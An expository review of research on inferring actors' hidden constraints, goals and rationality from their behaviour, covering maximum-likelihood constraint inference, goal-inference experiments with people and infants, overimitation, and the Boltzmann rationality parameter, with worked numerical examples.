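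### A test for machines

*AGENT*, a benchmark by Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), turned several infant experiments into animated videos for testing computer models. In its "unobserved constraints" scenario, a figure takes a roundabout path or jumps behind a screen. The screen then drops to reveal either an obstacle or nothing, and a model passes if it rates the empty version as more surprising. Shu and colleagues compared a neural network that learned from examples with a model that ran a planner inside a physical simulation and compared the planned path with the one in the video. The neural network had trouble when the test scenes differed from those in its training. Shu and colleagues concluded that a model needs some representation of how actors plan, either learned or built in.

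In AGENT, the model only has to judge an obstacle after seeing it, whereas an observer trying to find a hidden one has to search every place it could be.

### How to search for the missing constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this search. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers the reward function in a known situation. Scobee and Sastry instead assume that the observer knows the reward function but has a model of the situation that may be missing some constraints. A constraint is a state, action or feature of the environment that the actor never uses because it can't or isn't allowed to. For example, an observer with a general model of cars might find that one particular car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine.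 The algorithm treats the legal limit and the physical limit in the same way.

The actor is Boltzmann-rational over whole paths. If R is the total reward of a path, its probability is

P(path) = exp(R) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible path, and β is already included in the scale of the rewards. A constraint C removes some paths, and the probabilities of the others rise to fill the gap. If the observer has seen N independent paths, their joint probability under C is

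P(observed paths | C) = exp(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N

provided that none of them breaks C. If even one does, the probability is zero. Here Z(C) is the sum over the paths that C still allows.

The numerator is the same for every constraint, because the rewards of the observed paths don't depend on C. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C). Let m be the total probability, before adding C, of all the paths that C forbids. Then Z(C) = (1 − m)Z, and adding C multiplies the probability of the observations by 1/(1 − m)^N, which grows with m. So the most likely constraint rules out the largest share of the paths the observer expected, without ruling out any path the actor took. If all constraints are equally probable beforehand, it is also the most probable one afterwards.

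A grid of nine squares is enough to run the method by hand.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Home | M | Work |
| D | E | F |

A woman walks from Home to Work. She moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and never enters a square twice. Each step lowers utility by one unit, and β is 1. Of the nine possible routes, the direct one through M takes two steps and has a probability of 54%. Six routes take four steps and have a probability of 7.3% each, and two take six steps and have a probability of 1% each. On three mornings, the observer sees her walk through A, B and C.

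She never entered M, D, E or F, so any of them could be blocked. Routes through M had a total probability of 85%, compared with 24% for E and 16% each for D and F, so the algorithm selects M. A block at M makes each of her walks 6.8 times more probable and all three together about 320 times more probable.

The algorithm then looks for another constraint. With M blocked, only two routes remain, one along the top and one along the bottom, each with a probability of 50%. Blocking D, E or F would remove the bottom route and raise the probability of her walks to 100%. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted mix of routes is from the observed one. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in their main tests. The reduction is −ln(1 − m), where m is the total probability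 of the routes the constraint removes, so a threshold of 0.1 allows any constraint for which m is more than about 9.5%. The second constraint removes 50%, so the algorithm adds it.

That is a poor conclusion from three walks, because a woman choosing at random between two open routes would take the top one all three times with a probability of one in eight. The threshold does not depend on the number of walks observed, so the algorithm would add the same constraint after a single walk. With a prior probability, it would need stronger evidence to add a constraint. If a block on the bottom route starts at 5%, three walks along the top raise it to only 30%, whereas a block at M that starts at 5% rises to 94%. The problem disappears if she takes the bottom route even once, because her walks then cover every square except M.

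Scobee and Sastry recognize that their method can overfit. An algorithm free to forbid anything would forbid everything the actor had not done, because that always fits best. They therefore add simple constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. Searching directly for the best combination would soon become impractical. Two constraints chosen their way are guaranteed to remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and a long series at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

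### What it found in simulations and with people

Scobee and Sastry first tried the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 sample paths. It found forbidden squares, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay in the opposite direction, so actors would hardly ever have made that move anyway. A rule against something nobody wants to do does not change behaviour, so no method that relies on behaviour alone could find it. False constraints became rarer as the number of sample paths grew.

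They then used other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle, and divided the floor into one-foot squares. They learned the reward function from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. This was sensible because if people tend to drift to the left in an empty room, the reward function will include the drift, and the algorithm won't have to infer an obstacle to explain it.

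The algorithm correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but those were enough to make walking through the rest unlikely. It also marked three empty squares. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but might have added more false constraints. The test used only one obstacle and 16 people, so it shows that the method can work on human movement but not how often it will.

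### Where the method breaks

A single exception can make the algorithm miss a constraint. Suppose there is a fence at M and the woman climbs over it on the fourth morning because she is late. That walk would have zero probability if M were blocked, so the algorithm has to reject M, however many detours are in the data. It then adds a constraint at E, which still removes 24% of the expected routes. The observer has missed the real obstacle and inferred one that doesn't exist. Rejecting M would be correct if the obstacle were a solid wall, because nobody can walk through one, but people sometimes break rules. Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to respect the constraint, and they suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

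An observer with the wrong reward function can infer a constraint that doesn't exist. Suppose nothing blocks M, but the woman likes the shops along the top street and gets two units of pleasure from each of the squares A, B and C. She then takes the top route on 75% of mornings, and on three mornings in a row 42% of the time. An observer who thinks she cares only about distance will infer a wall at M. The algorithm treats the reward function and β as fixed, so it cannot attribute her choice to a liking for shops or a change in β.

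A third difficulty is that a prohibition can look just like a large penalty. If M is a muddy path with a crossing penalty of 5 units, the woman uses it on about 4% of mornings. An observer would have to see 78 detours in a row before the evidence favoured a wall over mud by 20 to 1. If the penalty is 10 units, the observer would need more than 11,000. The two explanations predict almost the same walks, as with the puddle and the wall, so mistaking the mud for a wall does little harm unless her reasons for walking change.

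The formula for path probabilities is exact only if the outcome of every action is certain. If the woman might slip into a forbidden square by accident, her path depends on luck as well as choice, so the method is only approximate.

### Learning from people who want different things

Watching people with different goals can correct some of these mistakes. The woman walking to work never enters the bottom row, so the observer cannot rule out that it is blocked. A neighbour who walks from D to F shows that it is open. If a third person walking from B to E also goes round M, although M lies directly between B and E, an obstacle at M becomes a more plausible explanation than a shared preference for avoiding it.

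Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use such variety in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method works without information about what any of the actors wants and without examples of unsafe behaviour. It describes each way of behaving by its average amount of certain features, such as a driver's speed, and assumes that safety means keeping weighted sums of these averages below fixed limits. Any mixture of two safe ways of behaving must then also be safe. For instance, if one driver averages 40 km/h and another 60, and both are safe, then driving like the first on half of all days and like the second on the rest is also safe.

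The observer can therefore be confident that behavior between the demonstrations is safe, even if the demonstrators pursued their goals poorly. Behavior outside that range might be unsafe, so if no one in the sample had a reason to drive at 80 km/h, the method will not classify that speed as safe, whether or not a rule forbids it. The method does not find the actual rule, but it avoids inferring a nonexistent obstacle from a wrong guess about someone's goals. It still requires every demonstration to be safe, so it does not solve the problem of the climbed fence.

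### The constraint depends on who was avoiding it

Even perfect demonstrations may not reveal which square is blocked. Suppose the only blocked square in the grid is E. D is then a dead end, because the woman could leave it only by going back to Home. She therefore avoids D as reliably as E, and her walks don't show which of the two is blocked. Scobee and Sastry's method allows for this. After adding a constraint, it also forbids every move that leads to a dead end, and it repeats this step until there are no more such moves to forbid.

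Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) examine the general case in *Your Learned Constraint Is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They prove that constraint learning tends to recover both the states in which failure has happened and those from which it has become unavoidable. Engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube. For example, a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but careful drivers are never in that position, so an algorithm that learns from them will forbid that position as well as the crash itself.

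The learned constraint is useful to someone who only wants to copy the same car, because it already leaves room to brake. It is less useful to someone who wants to know where the wall is, or who has a different vehicle. The actor's dynamics, meaning how its actions change its position and speed, determine which states are hopeless. At 20 metres per second, a car that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop, and a lorry with half that braking power needs 50. A lorry that followed the car's constraint would therefore start braking 25 metres too late, and a constraint learned from lorries would make the car brake much earlier than it needs to.

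## Inferring a goal the observer had not considered

Sometimes the observer can see that the street is clear and that the woman meant to walk as she did. Unless she is erratic, she must have wanted something the observer hadn't considered. Baker and colleagues measured how people make this inference. Their results also roughly indicate how much ordinary behaviour a model has to treat as noise when its list of possible goals is too short.

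### Aliens in a maze

Participants watched animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall extended from the bottom edge of the grid, and in some versions it had a gap that the alien could use as a shortcut. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the first experiment, 16 people rated 99 animations.

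Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In all four, the alien is Boltzmann-rational, but the kinds of goals it can have differ. In M1, the alien keeps one goal until it gets there. In M2, it may change its goal after any step. In M3, it has one final goal but may first visit one other square anywhere on the grid. H is a rule of thumb that takes the goal to be whatever the alien last moved towards. Mathematically, it is M2 with a goal that can change freely after every step.

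The models' predictions differ clearly in trials where the alien goes round the wall, although it could have used the gap, and then turns towards B. The gap was the quick way to B, so just before the turn people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. After the turn they rated B more likely. M2 matches both judgements because it allows the alien to change its goal. M1 still gives A a higher probability after the turn because all the earlier steps count against B. H matches the judgement after the turn but gives A and B about equal probability just before it, because the most recent step fits both.

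The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match, and the β at which the model matched them best.

| Model | Possible goals | Exp. 1 | β | Exp. 2 | β | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | −0.03 |
| M2 | A goal that can change | 0.97 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| M3 | A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
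| H | Whatever the last step pointed to | 0.96 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, M1 fits best at a β of 0.5. Between two moves that differ by one unit of cost, an alien with that β takes the better one 62% of the time, compared with 88% at M2's β of 2.0 and 92% at M3's β of 2.5. The aliens and their paths were the same for every model, and M1's β is lower only because M1 has no other way to account for a detour or a change of direction. A richer set of goals can explain some of this behaviour, which leaves less to attribute to noise.

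These values of β come from fitting people's ratings, so they don't directly measure how erratic the paths were. But Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable the paths themselves were under each model, independently of the ratings. On a log scale, where scores closer to zero are better, M2 scored −642 and M3 −652 in Experiment 1, both much better than M1's −774. H scored −779, slightly worse than M1, although it allows far more changes of goal. Extra goals improve a model only if they make the observed paths more probable than the many other paths they also allow.

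In Experiment 2, another 16 people watched each alien's complete journey and then rated which goal it "had in mind" at an earlier point. M1 and M3 matched these ratings poorly because they allow only one final goal per journey, so they predict the same ratings for every point along it, while people's ratings changed. The pattern in β did not hold here, as M2 fitted best at 0.5, the same value as M1. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have expected erratic aliens because they had read in the instructions that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Judging a path in hindsight may also be harder. M1 and M3 fitted so poorly that their best values of β mean little in this experiment. The comparison in Experiment 1 is good evidence that a missing goal can look like noise, but it doesn't establish that a richer model will always make the actor look more reliable.

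Experiment 3 tested when people infer a stop on the way to a goal. Each of 23 participants saw the same alien travel to one marked goal up to four times, and then judged which route it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other passed through a square where the alien might have stopped on purpose before. People expected it to visit that square if its earlier paths had bent towards it for no visible reason. They didn't expect this if a wall explained the bend, or if the bends were small and had no square in common. Longer detours made people more confident that the alien had meant to stop there, as did repeated visits from different starting points.

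M3 matched these judgements almost perfectly. M1 always predicts the direct route. Under M2 and H, each stop is a change of mind, so they predict further arbitrary changes.

Baker and colleagues give the everyday example of someone who strays slightly from the shortest way home. The person may have an errand or may just have strayed. An errand is more likely if they go several blocks out of their way at the same spot every day, and more likely still if they pass through that spot even when coming from the doctor instead of from work. The psychologist Fritz Heider used the term equifinality for this pattern of reaching the same place from different starting points.

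### When the movement is the goal

Unlike the aliens, which all had somewhere to go, Tim, the animated character in Schachner and Carey's experiments, hopped and slid in empty space. About half the viewers said his goal was to make those movements, but nobody said so when the same movements seemed to sort coloured balls into boxes.

People might say that the movements themselves were Tim's goal only because they can't think of another one. Schachner and Carey tested this by asking people whether Tim's next move was the one they had expected. In the ball-sorting version, the last ball belonged on the left, but continuing the pattern of his movements meant stepping to the right. Only 2 of 26 answers fitted the pattern. In the empty version, 36 of the 43 people who had named only the movements as his goal expected the pattern to continue. Of the people who watched the same video but thought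 he had an external goal, 15 of 26 expected this, which is close to chance. People's answers about Tim's goal were therefore associated with differences in what they expected him to do next.

As another check, everyone in the second experiment had to say what Tim was keeping secret, a question with no answer in the video. Nobody named the movements, and 42 of 60 people said that they didn't know or that there was no secret. People are evidently willing to reject a question that makes no sense to them. When Tim moved of his own accord, 14 of 30 people named the movements as his goal, but none did when a machine pushed him around while he slept.

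Schachner and Carey then varied whether the movements were efficient. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. If he stopped there, 28 of 30 people gave a goal outside the movement, usually putting the star in the box, and nobody said the movement itself was the goal. If he then jumped back again, 10 of 30 said that he just wanted to jump about. The number stayed about the same with a third, fourth and fifth set of jumps, at 12, 13 and 10 out of 30. It would have kept rising if people were responding to the amount of movement or repetition, and alternated if they were responding to whether Tim ended where he had started. A single trip away from the box was enough for some people to infer that moving was the goal, because it made putting the star in the box a poor explanation.

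These experiments confirm that people treat a movement as its own goal only if it looks deliberate and no outside goal explains it well. Trying outside goals first makes sense because any particular movement, before anyone sees it, is unlikely to be the goal. A few people said that Tim was dancing, exercising, performing a ritual or entertaining someone. Most of them also expected the pattern to continue, so people may recognise a dance partly by inferring that someone is moving for the sake of moving.

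### Actions that work because they are wasteful

Some actions would fail if they were efficient. For example, people wouldn't recognize a wave as a greeting if it looked just like reaching for a shelf. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose that people read a movement as a signal when it quickly becomes clear that it isn't meant to change anything in the physical world.

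Researchers first showed people a dot representing a person walking, and asked whether the person was communicating with someone watching from above. The further a path strayed from the shortest route, the more communicative people thought it was, with a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 when the researchers repeated the study. Repeating a movement also raised the ratings. The researchers then added borders that gave the walker a physical reason to take each path. The movements were the same, but now that a visible constraint explained them, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7.

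A wasteful path doesn't always look like a signal. For example, someone who zigzags towards a door still seems to want the door. Royka and colleagues built a model that calculates how probable a path is for each possible destination, and treats the path as communicative if no destination explains it. The model matched people's ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but people seem to expect a signal to become obvious quickly. The model underrated paths that went out and came straight back, which show early on that the walker has no destination. It overrated paths that wandered in one general direction and could have had a destination for much of the way.

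An odd movement can lead people to infer the presence of someone they can't see. Royka and colleagues showed short videos of a woman moving her hands to people in the United States and to the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, and asked whether anyone else was in the room. When she made an ordinary movement, such as wiping her hands, 25% of the American answers and 32% of the Tsimane' answers were yes. When she made a similar movement in an unusual position and repeated it, 95% and 79% were yes. Other tests showed a weaker effect among the Tsimane'. When asked which of two movements was communicative, they chose the unusual one over the ordinary one only 56% of the time, compared with 84% for the Americans. The Tsimane' may have understood the task differently.

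If nobody is there to receive a message, observers go back to saying that the actor just wanted to move that way. Some people use an ordinary purpose to hide a signal. Royka and colleagues mention those who scratch an eye with the middle finger so that they can make a rude gesture and deny it afterwards.

Coordination gives people another reason to do more than their own task requires. Someone who holds a door open takes a few seconds to save another person the trouble, which looks wasteful to an observer who considers only the holder's effort. Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, tested whether infants can consider both partners' effort. Fourteen-month-olds watched one animated shape push a ball through a gap in a wall and another carry it on from there. In the critical scene, each shape took the shortest route for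 its own part, but using a different gap would have shortened their combined route. Infants looked longer at this than at the same movements in a scene where no shorter combined route was available.

Each shape's own actions were efficient, so infants could notice the problem only by considering both journeys together. Holding a door is the reverse case, because one person's extra effort makes the pair more efficient. The experiment supports the idea that infants can add up two actors' effort. But this condition had only 16 infants and no scene in which one shape went out of its way for the other, so it doesn't show that infants would see such extra effort as justified. The evidence for adults is more direct. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) reviews studies in which adults chose routes that saved effort for the pair rather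 than for themselves. Adults also slow down, speed up or exaggerate a movement so that a partner can predict it more easily. An observer who doesn't know that there is a partner won't see the reason for any of these actions.

When two people take the same wasteful action, it can also show that they are connected. If two colleagues make the same pointless loop on the way to the office, one is probably following the other. In the walking example, an ordinary walker on a clear street takes the detour with a probability of 0.018. Two such walkers choosing independently both take it about three times in ten thousand. If the second always copies the first, both take it 18 times in a thousand, which is 56 times as often. When a wall leaves only the detour, both take it whether or not anyone is copying, so their shared route is no evidence of a connection.

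Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, found that 15-month-olds respond to this difference. The infants saw one character take a winding path through a maze and another take an equally winding path across open ground, where it could have gone straight. For half of the infants, a third character followed each of these characters in turn. At test, these infants looked at the screen for an average of 21 seconds when the follower joined the efficient character and 14 seconds when it joined the inefficient one. They seem to have expected the follower to prefer the character whose needlessly winding route it had copied.

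The other infants saw the third character only watch, and their looking times showed the opposite pattern. They looked for 10 seconds when it joined the efficient character and 17 seconds when it joined the inefficient one. Apparently, a character that wastes effort alone is a less attractive companion, but one whose wasted effort is copied is a more attractive one. Bas and Mascaro point out that copying an effortful and useless action also demonstrates trust in the person who did it first, which may help to explain why rituals bind groups together. But each group had only 16 infants, and they may have been tracking how predictable each path was, not how efficient.

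### Why children copy useless steps

Children face this problem when an adult shows them how to do something and includes a step that does nothing. They often copy the step, a behaviour psychologists call overimitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first reported it in three- and four-year-olds, who had to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, adults also overimitate, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop a step once they identify it as irrelevant.

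In overimitation, children copy an adult's seemingly unnecessary step, such as tapping a box before opening it. One explanation is that they think the step has a hidden function, and that the box might not open without the tap. This is a hidden constraint, because the direct method wouldn't work. The other explanation is that they infer a hidden goal, that the adult wanted to tap the box as well as open it, and copy both goals. Schachner and Carey favour this explanation for at least some overimitation. Related proposals hold that children copy the step to be like the adult or because they think it is a rule.

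Several findings support the idea that people copy useless steps because they suspect a hidden function. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults copied useless steps even though they didn't know they were in an experiment and weren't interacting with anyone who might expect them to copy. The paper describes a strategy of copying everything first, then dropping steps as experience shows they are unnecessary. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, the proportion of unnecessary actions that people copied fell over three attempts at a puzzle box, as this strategy predicts, but only from 0.46 to 0.38. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment by Frick and colleagues in which children copied less when the adult used one tool for the useless step and a different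 one for the useful step. When the same tool is used for both, a child may reasonably suspect that both steps do something.

Other findings are hard to explain by a hidden function. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used familiar objects so that children could easily see which steps mattered, yet 62% of them copied a useless step at least once, and older children did so more often. Children who copied an unnecessary action later rated it as more irrational than those who left it out did. If they had copied it because they thought it might be needed, they should have rated it as sensible. In a study that Rizvanović and colleagues describe, four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. They used the inefficient method more often when the adult who had shown it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient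 one when alone. A hidden mechanism would not explain this difference, because it would work the same way whoever was in the room.

Schachner and Carey also describe cases with and without a physical goal. If an adult grasps one of her ears, children grasp the same ear but often use the other hand. If she makes nearly the same movement but grasps the air beside her ear, they copy the movement more exactly. Infants are less likely to copy a toy mouse's hopping when it hops into a house than when it hops to the same spot with no house there. As in the adults' judgements about Tim, the movement matters more to the children when it has no other purpose.

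Rizvanović and colleagues tried to make a social goal more apparent by having two adults open a box together. They expected children to copy a useless tap with a stick more often after seeing adults coordinate, because the tap might then look like part of acting together. Of 101 children aged three to six, 58% copied the tap after one adult's demonstration and 49% after a joint one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two adults avoided looking at each other, and only one of them took out the reward, so the children may not have seen the demonstration as a joint action.

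The evidence suggests that children do both. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first but preferred the kind one's method once they knew that the task had more than one solution. While a child doesn't know whether a step is necessary, copying it is a precaution that takes little effort, and it makes little difference who showed it. Once the child knows that the step is optional, copying it reveals more about the child's relationship with the adult. Someone who only sees the child tap the box can't tell whether the child is doing it as a precaution or because of that relationship.

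### How a new goal comes to mind

In most of these experiments, either the researchers supplied a short list of goals or the actor's goal could be any place on a small map. In everyday life, people rarely have such a list. Mascaro and Csibra note that the assumption of efficiency helps an observer assess a goal that has already come to mind, but not think of one.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this step with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words. Their model considers only some of them. It completes the letters stacked so far into a likely word, then uses inverse planning to check whether someone spelling that word would have made the observed moves.

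Suppose the blocks spell "ink", and "pink" comes to mind. Then the player puts a T on top of the P. The P would still complete the word, but a player trying to spell "pink" probably wouldn't have covered it. The model therefore rejects "pink" and searches for another word.

A hundred people played eight rounds each, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their guesses with those of three models. One model completed words without checking them against the moves, one considered every possible word from the start, and one combined completion with checking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined model overlapped most with people's guesses, at 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for the exhaustive model and 0.30 to 0.32 for simple completion. These gaps are small, but a clearer difference appeared in rounds where the obvious completion no longer made sense. In those rounds, people and the combined model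 were considerably more accurate than simple completion, which suggests that people check their guesses against the moves.

The combined model resembled people most when it kept only two candidate words at a time. Considering so few saves effort but makes people easier to mislead with early moves. In one round, the first moves suggested "atom" or "custom" but were only made to reach other blocks, and people stuck with those words for some time. Checking can rule out a wrong goal but not suggest the right one, so an observer who has not thought of the right goal may keep the wrong one.

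### Some goal always fits

Baker and colleagues concede that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, a problem computer scientists had already encountered with reward functions. A goal with enough intermediate stops can fit the observed path exactly, including any accidental movements.

People also invent such goals easily. Royka and colleagues showed another group the same strange paths, described a setting in which communication was unlikely, and asked what the person was doing and how hard it was to think of an explanation. Strange paths weren't reliably harder to explain than direct ones. Likewise, about a third of those who saw Tim move about in empty space attributed outside goals to him that the video did not show. Being asked "What was Tim's intention?" may have encouraged this, although most people readily said that he had no secret or that they didn't know it.

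Three requirements can limit the goals an observer invents: the goal has to be plausible before the action, it has to make the rest of the action efficient, and it should predict what the actor does next. Participants in Baker and colleagues' third experiment followed all three. They ignored small bends in the alien's paths when the bends shared no square, and they became more confident that the alien meant to stop at a square when it kept returning there. But they were choosing between two routes drawn by the researchers, so they never had to reject a goal they had invented themselves.

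The restraint is weakest when the observer thinks of a goal only after seeing the action it would explain. In the walking example with a clear street, an observer who started with a 5% chance of an errand on the detour was 55% sure of it after one detour. Suppose instead that the 5% covers an errand anywhere in town, that only one of 100 equally likely places is on the detour, and that an errand anywhere else makes no difference to this choice of route. The probability of an errand on the detour is then only about 1% after one detour and about 10% after three, and it passes 50% only with the sixth. An observer who thinks of the bakery only after seeing the detour can easily give it the whole 5%, forgetting the 99 other places that might have come to mind if the woman had walked another way.

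Even after six detours, she might just have a habit of turning left at the first corner. The observer can test this by watching her set out from a different street. If she has an errand at the bakery, she will head there from the new street too, while a habit of turning left will probably take her somewhere else.

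## Treating the waste as noise with the Boltzmann parameter

An observer who finds no obstacle or plausible errand can still attribute the woman's detour to noise. Most of the models described so far do this with the Boltzmann formula, which makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × its value). Psychologists, economists and computer scientists reached this formula by different arguments, which predict that she will take the worse route equally often but give different reasons why.

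### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. At β = 1, the woman favours the direct route over the detour by 55 to one, and by Luce's rule she should still do so after a third route opens. It follows that each option has a fixed weight and that people choose options in proportion to their weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the justifications for the Boltzmann formula. But Luce's rule alone doesn't determine how an option's weight depends on its value. To get the exponential, we must also assume that adding the same amount to every option's value leaves the odds unchanged. If the woman's office starts serving free breakfast, both routes become more attractive by the same amount, and she should divide her mornings between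 them as before.

Economists often start from random utility, in which the woman always takes the route she values most, but the values shift from morning to morning with her mood, the weather and other things the observer can't see. If the shifts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, her choices fit the Boltzmann formula exactly. A β of 1 corresponds to shifts with a standard deviation of about 1.3 minutes, and halving β doubles the standard deviation. The shape of the curve matters most for large errors. The odds against her taking a route that is ten minutes longer are about 22,000 to one with Gumbel shifts, but would be more than 50 million to one with normally distributed shifts of the same standard deviation.

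To justify the formula, computer scientists mostly cite the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the most spread-out set of probabilities that fits what the observer knows. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied it to drivers' choices of route, because real driving data are noisy and imperfect. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula similarly for an actor who settles for "good enough" and so falls short of the best option by some average amount.

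Suppose there are three routes of 5, 7 and 9 minutes, and the observer knows only that the woman loses one minute a day on average. She might take the shortest route on three days out of four and the longest on the fourth, or split her days equally between the two shorter ones. The most spread-out probabilities with this average are 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, which the Boltzmann formula gives when β is about 0.42. If she loses only half a minute a day, β rises to 0.76. This argument rests on the observer's ignorance and assumes nothing about how the woman thinks, so it gives no reason to expect her real errors to have this pattern.

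The last justification is that thinking is costly. Tan and colleagues describe a model in which people spend energy on finding out which option is best. One version supposes that the woman has a default, which is what she would do without thinking, and that she pays for departing from it. She then maximises

average value − (1/β) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her choices and her default, and 1/β is the price of thought. If by default she would take each route equally often, the result is the Boltzmann formula. If her default is a habit, the formula also multiplies each route's weight by its default probability. A woman who would take the detour on 99% of mornings without thinking still takes it on 64% of them at β = 1, compared with 2% for someone who has no habit.

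These accounts can predict the same behaviour but imply different ways of helping. If the woman's tastes vary from day to day, she was right to take the detour this morning, and a helper who steers her back to the direct route is interfering. If she took the detour without stopping to think, she might be grateful for the same help.

### How β changes the evidence

The table compares an ordinary walker, for whom the detour is 4 units worse than the direct route, with a walker whose errand makes the detour 2 units better. The street is clear, both walkers have the same β, and 5% of walkers have the errand.

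| β | Ordinary walker takes the detour | Walker with an errand takes it | Probability of an errand after one detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 55% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 73% | 24% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 88% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 98% | 99% |

The routes and the errand are the same in every row, but at a low β the detour gives almost no evidence about the errand. At β = 0.1, it takes thirteen detours in a row to shift the odds as far as one does at β = 1. The errand changes the value of one route by 6 units, so no single choice of route can multiply the odds by more than exp(6β), which is 1.8 at β = 0.1.

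*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that this holds for reward functions in general. An observer that assumes a β of 0 keeps its initial beliefs, and one that assumes a higher β concentrates its beliefs on fewer reward functions. Jeon and colleagues point out that as β grows without limit, each choice comes to rule out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

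### Why behaviour cannot separate β from reward

In the Boltzmann formula, β appears only multiplied by the value of an option. That value is a sum of expected rewards, so doubling every reward doubles it. Since

exp(β × Q) = exp(½β × 2Q)

an actor with doubled rewards and half the β makes every choice with the same probability as before, and no amount of behaviour can tell the two apart.

This prevents an observer from comparing how strongly two people care. Suppose two neighbours both take the direct route on 98% of mornings. One may lose one unit of utility per minute and have a β of 1, while the other loses two units per minute and has a β of 0.5. If a car has one free seat, an observer can't tell from their walks which of them would gain more from it. The observer can still compare one person's preferences with each other, because those comparisons depend only on ratios. If an errand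 is worth six minutes of walking to one neighbour, changing the scale of her utility doesn't change that.

To get a single answer, the observer has to fix something that behaviour doesn't reveal. If the observer sets β to 1 for everyone, which assumes that all people are equally reliable, a more consistent person will seem to care more. That same person will seem more reliable if the observer assumes that all people care equally and gives everyone's rewards the same overall size. The walking example relied on a different assumption, that each minute lowers every walker's reward by one unit. Without it, the observer could not have said that one walker's β was ten times another's.

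Economists who study travel have the same problem. Suppose a model of commuters' choices has coefficients of −0.1 per minute of travel and −0.5 per pound of cost. Neither number means much alone, because both would double if the same commuters chose twice as consistently. Economists therefore fix the size of the random shifts by convention and report the ratio, which here is 20 pence a minute, or £12 an hour. If they compared the raw per-minute coefficients for two cities, they could conclude that commuters in one city were more impatient when they were only more consistent.

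*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games. Each player responds noisily to the other's noisy play, and the observer sees how often each player makes each move. A player who seems to have only weak preferences among the moves may be choosing unreliably in a game with high stakes or reliably in one with low stakes.

Their method first uses the frequencies of the moves to estimate the payoffs divided by the noise. It then works out the noise by assuming that the payoff weights have a known length (the square root of the sum of their squares). The answer is unique only if the moves supply enough independent equations and the players don't choose uniformly at random. In a simulation, Virk and colleagues set the true length to 5 and the noise to 2, then tried assumed lengths from a tenth of the true one to ten times it. The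 relative sizes of the payoffs stayed accurate throughout, but the method couldn't determine their absolute size, and its estimate of the noise was wrong by the same factor as the assumed length. For example, an observer who assumed a length of 1 would put the noise at 0.4.

### Setting β

Many researchers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one value for every kind of behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues instead tested measuring β first. They gave the person a practice goal that the observer knew, found the β that made the person's choices most probable, and used that β later to infer unknown goals. Because the rewards in the practice task are known, this also settles the scale.

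In simulated grids with 1,000 candidate reward functions, four practice goals with five choices each were enough to estimate β well. When the simulated people were very unreliable, inferences using the fitted β were much better than those using a β of 1, and about the same as those using the true value.

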